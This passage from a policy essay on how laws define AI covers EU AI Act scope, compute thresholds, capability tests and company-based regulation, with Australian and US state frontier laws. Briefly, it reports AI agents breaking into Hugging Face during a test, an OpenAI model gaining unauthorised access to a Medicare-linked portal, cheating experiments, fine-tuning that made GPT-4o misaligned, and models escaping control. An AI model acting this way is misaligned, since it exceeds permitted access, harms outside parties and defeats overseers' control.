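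They thus narrowed the Act through its list of high-risk uses and left the definition of AI broad. This is less careless than it sounds, because the definition alone imposes very little. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, since the duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A definition that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too broad. Including a spam filter places almost no burden on its maker, but excluding software used to assess benefits claims means it can't be treated as high-risk, whatever it does to a claimant.

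The Omnibus also restated that if a high-risk AI system was developed without training a model on data, the Act's data-quality standards apply only to the data used to test it. EU law therefore still treats some systems that do not learn as AI, as it did in 2021.

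## What is gained and lost with a broad or a narrow scope?

The EU has kept a broad definition of AI and limited the duties that follow from it. Supporters of a focus on emergent hazards would narrow the definition instead. That would spare the makers of simple software some paperwork and leave regulators more time for advanced systems, but it would do nothing for someone treated unfairly because of a simple program.

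### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett draws six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. A definition must be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It must be precise, and non-experts should be able to understand it. US courts can strike down a statute so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in 1926. A definition should also be practicable, so that a company can apply it easily with information it already has, and flexible enough to still work as the technology changes.

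Schuett then tested definitions of AI by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments, and found that they clearly met only the last requirement. Many compare machines with human intelligence, a concept that is also disputed. He doubts that a better definition exists, because the term "AI" will always include systems with very different risks. Judges would face the same problem if the details were left to them.

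He would have legislators begin with the risk they want to reduce and define the law's scope by whatever causes it. The cause may be a technical approach, such as reinforcement learning, an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as making decisions without a human. His verdicts, which he admits are subjective, come out as follows:

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
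|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Flexible | Passes | Unknown | Debatable | Passes |

Schuett's alternatives do better than "AI", but all fail the second requirement. He concedes that no single technique accounts for all the relevant risks, and that today's techniques may not last. Capabilities alone are also too broad, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects.

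He therefore recommends combining elements, for example in a law that covers facial recognition only when it is used for police work and based on supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples). This makes the law more precise and less over-inclusive. But each extra condition can only narrow what the law covers, so under-inclusiveness gets worse. The example law would not cover police face-matching software built in some other way.

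The technical element is also less precise than it appears in the table. Schuett wanted the EU to treat a recruiting tool based on simple statistics differently from one based on supervised learning, but a logistic regression fitted to past hiring decisions is both simple statistics and supervised learning.

Schuett expects techniques and applications to be less useful for defining scope when systems match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Nobody knows which technique will produce such a system, and it would not have a particular application. Generality itself is too vague to define, so he suggests naming capabilities that might lead to it, such as the ability to improve itself repeatedly. This advice fits the proposal's focus on advanced systems, but it gives much less support to a general exemption for rule-based software, because a wrongful benefit cut is the same risk whether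 a person or a training procedure chose the rule.

### An invented example: 1,000 systems

How much a narrow law misses depends on how common harmful systems are and how regulators spend their time. Nobody has good figures for either, so all the numbers here are invented.

A hypothetical country uses 1,000 automated systems. Of the 900 that are rule-based, 18 (2%) do serious harm, as do 10 (10%) of the 100 that learn from data. A learning system is five times as likely to be harmful, but most of the harmful systems are rule-based. The regulator has time to review 200 systems, and a review always uncovers serious harm if there is any.

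A narrow law covers only the learning systems. The regulator reviews all 100, finds the 10 harmful ones and never looks at the other 18. Under a broad law, the result depends on the order of work:

random order: 200 × 28/1,000 = 5.6 harmful systems found

learning systems first: 10 + 100 × 18/900 = 12 harmful systems found

A broad law does about half as well as the narrow one if the regulator picks at random, and slightly better if the regulator starts where harm is most likely.

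A count of systems weights every harm equally, which is unrealistic, so the next table counts units of damage instead. In the first column, every harmful system does one unit of damage, and in each of the other two columns, one kind of harmful system does ten units.

| Law and order of work | Equal damage | Rule-based systems do 10 times as much | Learning systems do 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
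| Narrow, all learning systems | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Broad, 200 at random | 5.6 | 38 | 23.6 |
| Broad, learning systems first | 12 | 30 | 102 |
| Broad, 200 rule-based systems only | 4 | 40 | 4 |

If a harmful learning system does *s* times as much damage as a harmful rule-based one, the narrow law uncovers 10*s* units of damage and random review under the broad law uncovers 3.6 + 2*s*. The narrow law uncovers less only when *s* is below 0.45, which means each harmful rule-based system does more than about 2.2 times as much damage as a harmful learning one. That is possible, since a single rule-based scheme like Robodebt can reach hundreds of thousands of people.

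The narrow law never does better than the broad law with learning systems first, however large *s* becomes. A regulator free to set its priorities under a broad law can always do what the narrow law would require, then use any remaining time on something else. The argument for a narrow law therefore has to be that breadth has drawbacks of its own, or that regulators won't choose their priorities well.

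Both are plausible. Suppose the broad law requires the regulator to process a file for every rule-based system, and each file takes a ninth of the time of a review. The 900 files then take as much time as 100 reviews, and the regulator finds only 10 harmful systems under the broad law, the same number as under the narrow one. If the files take any longer, the regulator finds more under the narrow law.

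The narrow law can also catch more harmful systems if reviews are unreliable. Suppose a review catches a harmful system only 60% of the time. Under the narrow law, the regulator can review each learning system twice, which catches 84% of the 10 harmful ones, or 8.4, if the second review is independent of the first. If the broad law requires the regulator to spread its 200 reviews over 200 systems, the regulator finds at most 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. Advanced systems are hard to test, so unreliable reviews may be the more realistic case, though a second review will add little if it misses the same problems as the first.

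### Wide scope, few duties

The example assumes that covered systems are reviewed, but a law can cover many systems and burden only a few of them. Renda and Engler (2023) made this point about the draft AI Act in *What's in a name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS. The European Commission estimated that the draft's heavy requirements would have applied to less than 10% of AI systems.

In the invented country, a law could cover all 1,000 systems, require most owners only to list their systems in a public register, and reserve audits for systems that decide about benefits or jobs. Compliance would then cost very little for most of the 882 harmless rule-based systems. The regulator would also know that the harmful rule-based systems existed, which it might not under a narrow law.

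Renda and Engler also saw a weakness in the draft, which applied the same full set of requirements to every high-risk use, regardless of how the system worked or what could go wrong with it. Their "third way" would keep the broad definition but have a European AI Office and the regulators of each sector specify which techniques and applications are high-risk in a given context. Officials would still have to distinguish simple from complex software, but they could do so differently for hospitals and border posts, and correct the distinction without new legislation.

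That flexibility reduces certainty about what the law covers. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, also prefers a broad definition, but one that only legislators can change. A company that has spent a year establishing that a law doesn't apply to it would presumably also want changes limited in this way.

### The case for breadth

Renda and Engler's most basic argument is that simple algorithms can also harm the people they are used to make decisions about. A linear regression is as opaque as a neural network to someone who is given no explanation of the decision. An error in a person's data can do damage in even the most rudimentary program, and researchers have documented racial and gender bias in software since the 1970s. Renda and Engler accept that complex algorithms may make such problems more frequent or harder to fix.

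A broad scope would also stop companies from avoiding the law by changing their software. AlgorithmWatch and the digital rights group Access Now warned in a joint statement, *Protect people’s rights, don’t narrow down the scope of the AI Act*, that exempting simpler systems would open loopholes and discourage the use of advanced techniques. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, wrote in *Wired* that restricting the definition of AI to "complex" machine learning was a problem. According to the Hertie School, where she teaches, she thought it could lead to a lack of oversight, while a simple, broad definition would encourage developers to build clear, maintainable systems. She has since called the final Act "rock-solid" in the abstract of *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025).

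Renda and Engler describe how a developer could avoid regulation by training a model and then translating it into step-by-step code. This is easy for a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a computer has derived from past cases, because each question becomes one "if" statement. The EU's definition should still cover such a program, but an inspector would have to prove that the rules came from a model, and the code would look handwritten. Civil society groups were still worried about such conversions in January 2025, when their letter, published by Statewatch as *Human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines*, asked the Commission to address them.

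Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, draw a parallel with EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targets those made with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes and may produce crops that are just as risky or riskier. The parallel is imperfect because breeders had used mutagenesis for decades before the EU legislated, but it shows that regulating one technique can favour another that is no safer.

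None of these writers measures how often firms would switch. A firm gains by switching only if complying with the law costs more than giving up the learned model. Suppose compliance costs €100,000 a year. A large bank whose model saves it €300,000 a year compared with a simple points table will keep the model and comply. A small lender that saves €30,000 will use the points table. Avoidance should therefore be most common among firms that save the least by using a learned model. Some customers may benefit if the lender publishes the table, but a narrow law would not require it to.

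The avoidance argument is much weaker for a law about advanced agents, whose behaviour nobody can rewrite as rules. Their developers could still avoid the law in other ways, for instance by staying just below a threshold.

### The case for narrowness

The Center for Data Innovation made the opposite case in January 2023. In *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*, Grady (2023) argued that the draft's broad definition penalised technologies that posed no novel risks. He argued that it should cover only the approaches that create significant challenges, mainly machine learning that people cannot interpret. If a hand-written program can discriminate in the same way as a clerk following a rulebook, the law that already applies to the clerk should be enough.

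A law with a broad scope can impose light duties, but every company near the boundary still has to find out whether it is covered and record its reasoning, even if it concludes that it isn't. This burden is heaviest for small firms, because a legal opinion costs about the same for a program with 50 users as for one with 50,000.

The EU's member governments and the AI industry also argued that a definition confined to machine learning would give more legal certainty. Renda and Engler argue that it would give less, because many products combine a learned model with hand-written rules, and the provider would have to work out which part the law covers. Both sides have a point, since every definition has borderline cases. But mistakes usually matter less in the doubtful cases under a broad definition, such as spreadsheets, than in those under a narrow one, such as credit and benefit scores. The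 argument for a broad definition is therefore stronger on legal certainty, provided that the duties on simple systems stay light.

Regulators' limited attention is a stronger reason for a narrow scope. The invented example shows how paperwork on hundreds of harmless systems can cancel the benefit of covering them. A new agency with few technical staff could easily spend too much of its time on such systems, because files on simple programs close quickly and improve its statistics, while an investigation of an advanced model may take months and find nothing. A separate budget and staff for advanced systems would deal with this problem without exempting anyone.

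### Technology neutrality in the AI Act

Advocates of broad and narrow scope have both appealed to technology neutrality, the principle that law should address effects and functions rather than name particular technologies. A carbon trading scheme is neutral because it puts a price on emissions without prescribing how factories reduce them. The EU adopted the principle for telecommunications in 2002 and has used it widely since.

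*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) examines how governments, companies and campaigners used the idea of technology neutrality in nine documents from the making of the AI Act. Industry groups mostly wanted neutrality to leave innovators free, whereas civil society wanted it to ensure that the law would still protect people when the technology changed. Ojanen finds that the parties often used the principle as a pretext for their interests without defining it. Grady's paper, for example, calls for rules aimed at one kind of AI, despite its title. Ojanen rightly calls this a request for technology-specific law.

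General-purpose models were the hardest case because the 2021 draft regulated particular uses of AI, and these models can be used for almost anything. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers proposed duties for the models themselves, with stricter ones for the largest. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such", and industry groups agreed. The lawmakers added the duties anyway. Ojanen concludes that this departure from neutrality made the Act more future-proof, since it would otherwise have been severely outdated.

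This conclusion follows partly from the method, since Ojanen judges future-proofness in part by how readily a law's scope takes in new technology. The study also examines texts rather than enforcement, and Ojanen acknowledges that the Act's durability will depend on how officials apply it. But the draft did have a gap, because a law organised around uses could not cover a model until somebody had chosen a use for it.

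Ojanen identifies another gap that matters for emergent hazards. The Act relies heavily on monitoring after release, and its requirement that providers of high-risk systems manage "reasonably foreseeable" risks is likely to miss hazards that nobody foresaw. Technology-neutral wording leaves a lot to the private bodies that write technical standards, where industry has great influence. Technology-specific rules go out of date sooner, but this can be an advantage if it forces parliaments to debate them again.

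The EU's experience therefore supports special rules for advanced systems, but it doesn't support dropping the rules for other systems, because lawmakers added the special rules to a broad law.

### Tools that suit one kind of AI

Another problem with a single law for everything is that the same regulatory tools do not work on every system. Wang, Barocas and their co-authors compare predictive AI with generative AI. Developers train predictive AI for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. They train generative AI on broad patterns in data, and people then put it to many uses. Regulators designed most of their tools for predictive AI.

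| Tool | Why it works for predictive AI | What goes wrong with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules on notice, explanation and discrimination | Nearly all the systems help to make decisions about people | Writing a children's story and drafting a contract raise different concerns |
| Testing before release | The task is known, and testers can compare predictions with real outcomes | There is no single task, and small changes in prompts or further training alter the results |
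| One body of expertise | The main concerns are fairness, transparency and accountability | Copyright, defamation and biological weapons need different laws and experts |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | The developer usually knows what the customer will use the system for | The developer cannot foresee many of the uses, and other firms adapt the model in between |

Wang and Barocas argue that when legislators try to cover all of generative AI with one set of rules, they can regulate only the few features that every model shares, such as size, so the rules apply widely but have little substance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it. Wang and Barocas think such an assessment can't be reliable without knowing who will use the model and how.

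Their comparison suggests a different boundary from the proposal's. They concentrate on learned models, but the reasons in the middle column apply equally to the city council's ten-line scoring rule, which also has one task and which an auditor can test against known cases. For choosing tools, a hand-written points table belongs in the same group as a fitted credit score, and a general-purpose agent belongs in a different one. The old credit-scoring models whose status the proposal leaves unclear would then fall under the same rules as other software that makes decisions about people.

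Wang, Barocas and their co-authors would regulate the uses and consequences of generative AI rather than the technology itself. They would let technical features determine a rule's scope only if neutral rules are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the harm. They also want regulators to look beyond the AI. Someone who gets a dangerous idea from a chatbot still needs biological materials and a laboratory, so controls on suppliers may prevent an attack even if the model's safeguards fail.

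This is good advice for misuse, but it works less well for the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test. The break-in involved no customer, no intended harmful use and no supplier of materials to inspect, so a rule on uses would have had little to apply to before the attack. This is a reason to think the first condition can be met.

### Australia tries both

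Australia has argued over the same choice since August 2025, when the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, published an interim report on digital technology. *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (Pollock, 2025) reported that the Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, and feared that poorly designed rules would stifle this growth. The Commission advised the government to look for gaps in existing law first, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort, for uses where regulators could neither adapt existing law nor write technology-neutral rules. It also advised the government to pause its plans for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI until the search for gaps was complete.

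Gradient Institute responded that if "AI" in these recommendations were replaced with a new form of transport whose abilities are fixed and well understood, none of the guiding principles would need to change. The Institute took this as a sign that the advice wasn't really about AI. The advice assumed that AI would change slowly enough for a review of the gaps to keep up, that existing regulators and courts could understand it, and that they could manage its effects one use at a time. The Institute considered none of these assumptions safe for advanced AI.

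The real dispute was over the pause. Pausing makes sense if waiting is safe, because a later rule can draw on better evidence. Gradient Institute could not show that waiting was dangerous, only that progress might be anything from slow to extremely rapid and that nobody could rule out extremely rapid progress. It also wanted a national research body before any broad mandatory rules, so the two sides were closer on immediate legislation than they sounded. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (December 2025), still treated technology-specific regulation as a last resort.

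An incident in June 2026 then prompted the government to act. An OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. No Australian agency had chosen to use the model in this way, so a review of AI uses would be very unlikely to have listed it. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced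 models and had not set a date for introducing the legislation.

A much broader duty takes effect first, on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must state in their privacy policies if a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals. Neely (2026) notes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the duty applies even when a person reviews the program's output. The term "computer program" covers a benefits calculator as well as a language model, so no one has to decide what counts as AI.

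Australia is thus combining heavy duties for a few companies with a light duty for many organisations. The light duty is cheap to comply with but achieves little. If it had applied to Robodebt, a welfare recipient could have learned from a privacy policy that a program was involved in assessing her debt, but not that it divided her yearly income by 26.

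## Can computing power, capability or company size mark out advanced systems?

Australia's planned law for frontier companies starts from the most advanced models, so it doesn't have to define where AI begins. Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois already do something similar, using a model's training compute. A compute threshold settles the cases that the verb "infers" leaves in doubt. A benefits calculator uses no training compute. Fitting a regression with 13 weights to 100,000 old cases in 1,000 passes takes roughly 8 billion operations, and the EU's threshold for its heaviest duties on models is more than a million billion times higher. But a threshold that easily excludes simple software may still be a poor guide to which systems create emergent hazards.

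### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that works for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token, the network performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the weight should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

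6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training a model about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, can take 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but only 36% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

Training a small model can take more compute than training a larger one if the small model is trained on more data. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed in use. The Commission accepts estimates that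 are accurate to within 30%.

### The EU's two lines

The AI Act places light duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy, on general-purpose models. The Commission's indicative test for such a model is whether it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10²², according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The test has exceptions, since a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

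Heavier duties, such as testing the model and protecting it from theft, apply only to models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute as evidence of these capabilities and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

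A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which may be before training starts. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, for instance by presenting benchmark results showing that it performs worse than the best models. It must supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the danger, which seems right because safeguards can fail and the duties exist partly to check them.

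The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to its *Article 52* page, which shows the law as of July 2026. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria that include the model's size, its data and the kinds of input and output it handles. A recital on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website adds the number of business and end users. That last criterion could matter for a companion chatbot with a modest model and millions of users, since any harm it does to society would depend on its reach.

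"Most advanced" is a weak guide to hazard because the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model might fail to get an exemption one year and succeed two years later, even though the model was no less capable. Defenders may have better tools by then, but the definition doesn't take that into account. Meanwhile, more and more ordinary models are passing the fixed threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, though a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

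### Three states with nearly the same definition

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. "Foundation model" is close to the EU's "general-purpose model". Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about it. The more demanding duties fall on large frontier developers, which had combined revenues with their affiliates above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

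The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, defined large developers by how much they had spent on training frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. An analysis on JD Supra says the law covered such a model if its compute had cost more than $5 million. The governor signed only on condition that lawmakers amend the Act, and she approved the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's revenue test replaced the spending test. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mentions distilled models,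 and it exempts academic research at the state's universities.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with thresholds that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls materially identical to the other two. The main addition is that large developers must pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set January 2028 as the start date.

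| | EU rules on systemic risk | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | No test | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Harm in view | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
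| Exceptions above the line | The provider can argue for one | None in the definition for a weak model |
| Additions below the line | The Commission can designate a model | None in the definition |

The three states call the harm in the table "catastrophic risk" and limit it further by cause. The risk counts only if it comes from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the model's conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Escaping control is the closest of these to an emergent hazard. But the risk must also be "foreseeable", which fits poorly with hazards that nobody foresaw. The EU's definition contains a similar condition.

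The words "single incident" exclude even more. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and his co-authors fear would consist of many small, lawful decisions, none of which need cause a billion dollars of damage. In New York and Illinois, a fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a repeat of the 2010 flash crash caused by advanced agents would probably not qualify. The EU's definition is broad enough to cover both cases, but it is much vaguer than a threshold of 50 people, because a company can't easily tell how large an effect on "society as a whole" must be.

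### Hooker's criticism

Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform large old ones, and many improvements come from better data, further training, access to tools or extra computation while the model is in use. A threshold based on past models may therefore miss dangerous new models.

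Gains in training efficiency alone weaken any fixed compute threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute, 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and fall below the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At fourteen months, the new model would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and still be just above the threshold.

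In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models, on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had built R1 on a model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. Training that base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold, if only active parameters are counted. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, but most of those operations never take place. Later that year, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stages of training.

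Distillation widens the gap. DeepSeek also used answers from R1 to train much smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems from a US school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's far more general GPT-4o. A distilled model may be weak at other tasks, but an attacker may need only one skill.

The counting rules can leave out most of the computation behind a distilled model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train a new model with 8 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the data takes another 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission counts this second figure if the data stay private, but it never counts the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model. The total is about 8.5 ×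 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. If the developer puts the data online, the computation used to generate them need not be counted either, and the total falls below even the indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

Changing a model's behaviour can take even less compute. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 coding examples. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the 400-billion-parameter model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold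 would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a million times what the coding examples would take.

None of the four laws counts the computation used to run a finished model. Yet in December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 raised its score on a set of visual puzzles from 75.7% to 87.5% when its testers allowed it 172 times as much computation. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and generating text takes two, so the 400-billion-parameter model will have used as much computation in operation as in training once it has written 45 trillion tokens. A popular model could plausibly write that much, and a regulator who looked only at training computation would not notice.

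Groups of agents cause a different problem, because a threshold applies to each model separately. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Two of the models in Vaid's cheating experiments were each about this size. Running a thousand copies of such a model does not change its training compute, but may greatly increase what the system does. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the hazard depends on what the agents can see of one another's work.

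### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best available measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. Compute tends to rise with capability. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can partly check it against records of chips and cloud services. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler think a regulator should decide what safeguards a model needs from that closer examination, not from compute.

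The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the state's criteria for revising its definitions: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on compute does well on all of these, but one based on what a model turns out to do cannot meet the first.

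Efficiency gains also threaten the filter less than they seem to. A company with a large budget can use the same improvements as its small rivals, so it will often reach a new ability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown made this argument in 2023, and it implies that regulators who watch the biggest training runs will usually see a dangerous ability some time before it becomes cheap. R1 fits this pattern, but it was released only about four months after the preview of o1, and an early warning is useful only if somebody can act on it when the cheap version arrives.

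Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens to models below the threshold. Hooker's criticism is very damaging if those models are simply free of duties, but much weaker if officials can add a model when other evidence shows it to be dangerous. Hooker suggested that governments that insist on thresholds adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures of risk. The AI Act partly does this through designation, so it comes closer to Heim and Koessler's filter than the state laws do. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left them for future legislation.

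A high compute threshold will not keep the number of covered models small for long. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then, models below the threshold may be more capable than any lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

### Testing what a model can do

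A capability test would select models by what they can do rather than by the computing power used to train them. A law could, for example, cover any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a test would include efficient or distilled models that fall below a compute threshold, and exclude huge models with mediocre abilities.

A drawback of capability thresholds is that someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs an invented figure of €200,000. Testing all 327 models that Epoch AI had placed certainly or possibly above 10²³ FLOP would cost about €65 million. Testing only the 30 or so that it had counted above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 would cost about €6 million. The saving is a good reason to use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to determine which duties apply. SB 53 comes close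 to this, because it requires large developers above its compute threshold to describe how they identify dangerous capabilities, though they choose the capability thresholds themselves.

Test results can also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. It had not established that the model needed those safeguards. A company can choose to be cautious in such cases, but a statute needs a rule for them. Developers have a reason to test well if the law applies to models with inconclusive results, and a reason to test badly if it exempts them.

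Even perfect capability tests would miss harmful behaviour that needs no new skill, as the experiments on cheating and fine-tuning showed. Testers could also try to measure models' tendencies, but these vary too much between settings to be used to define which models a law covers. Capability tests work best for abilities on a list, and an emergent hazard may well involve an ability that is not on it.

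### Regulating the developer as a whole

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes basing regulation on the company instead of the model. A law could apply, for example, to firms that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development. Its duties would cover a firm's security, how it handles risk, and what it does with unreleased models. The paper compares this with financial regulation, in which regulators supervise a bank as an institution as well as its individual products.

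One advantage of a test based on a company's spending is that nobody has to decide where one model ends and the next begins. Developers constantly update models, combine them and build new ones from old ones. Suppose a company trains three separate models at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and runs them together as one agent. None of them reaches California's threshold, although their combined compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A spending test would still cover the company, even if it moved effort from training to use.

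The approach also covers unreleased models, such as one of those behind the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Once a provider plans to release a model, the Commission treats the provider's duties as beginning when the main training run starts, but that does little about a model meant only for use inside the company. The state laws explicitly cover internal use, and in this respect they already regulate the developer more than the product.

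Their company test, by contrast, narrows the law, because the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a model on 2 × 10²⁶ operations counts as small if it has no revenue. New York's original spending test would have covered it, as would Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which is based on how much a firm spends on AI research.

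Company size is nevertheless a weak guide to the hazards posed by small developers. An entity-based law does not cover someone who retrains a large developer's openly released model, or a small laboratory with an efficient method. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the second gap as a limit of the approach. The approach best fits the hazards of the next few years if the most dangerous work stays inside a handful of rich companies, and R1 is a reason to doubt that it will.

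The next table applies the three tests to some hypothetical emergent hazards. "Covered" means that the law would apply to somebody involved, though it might not prevent the harm.

| Hazard | Compute line | Capability test | Company test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's unreleased frontier agents attack an outside firm | Covered, if the law includes internal use | Covered, if testers had found hacking ability | Covered |
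| A small laboratory's distilled model can unexpectedly help to make a weapon | Missed | Covered, if somebody tests for it | Missed |
| A small firm's fine-tuning makes an open frontier model malicious | Original developer only | Missed, if the model's abilities are unchanged and not on the list | Original developer only |
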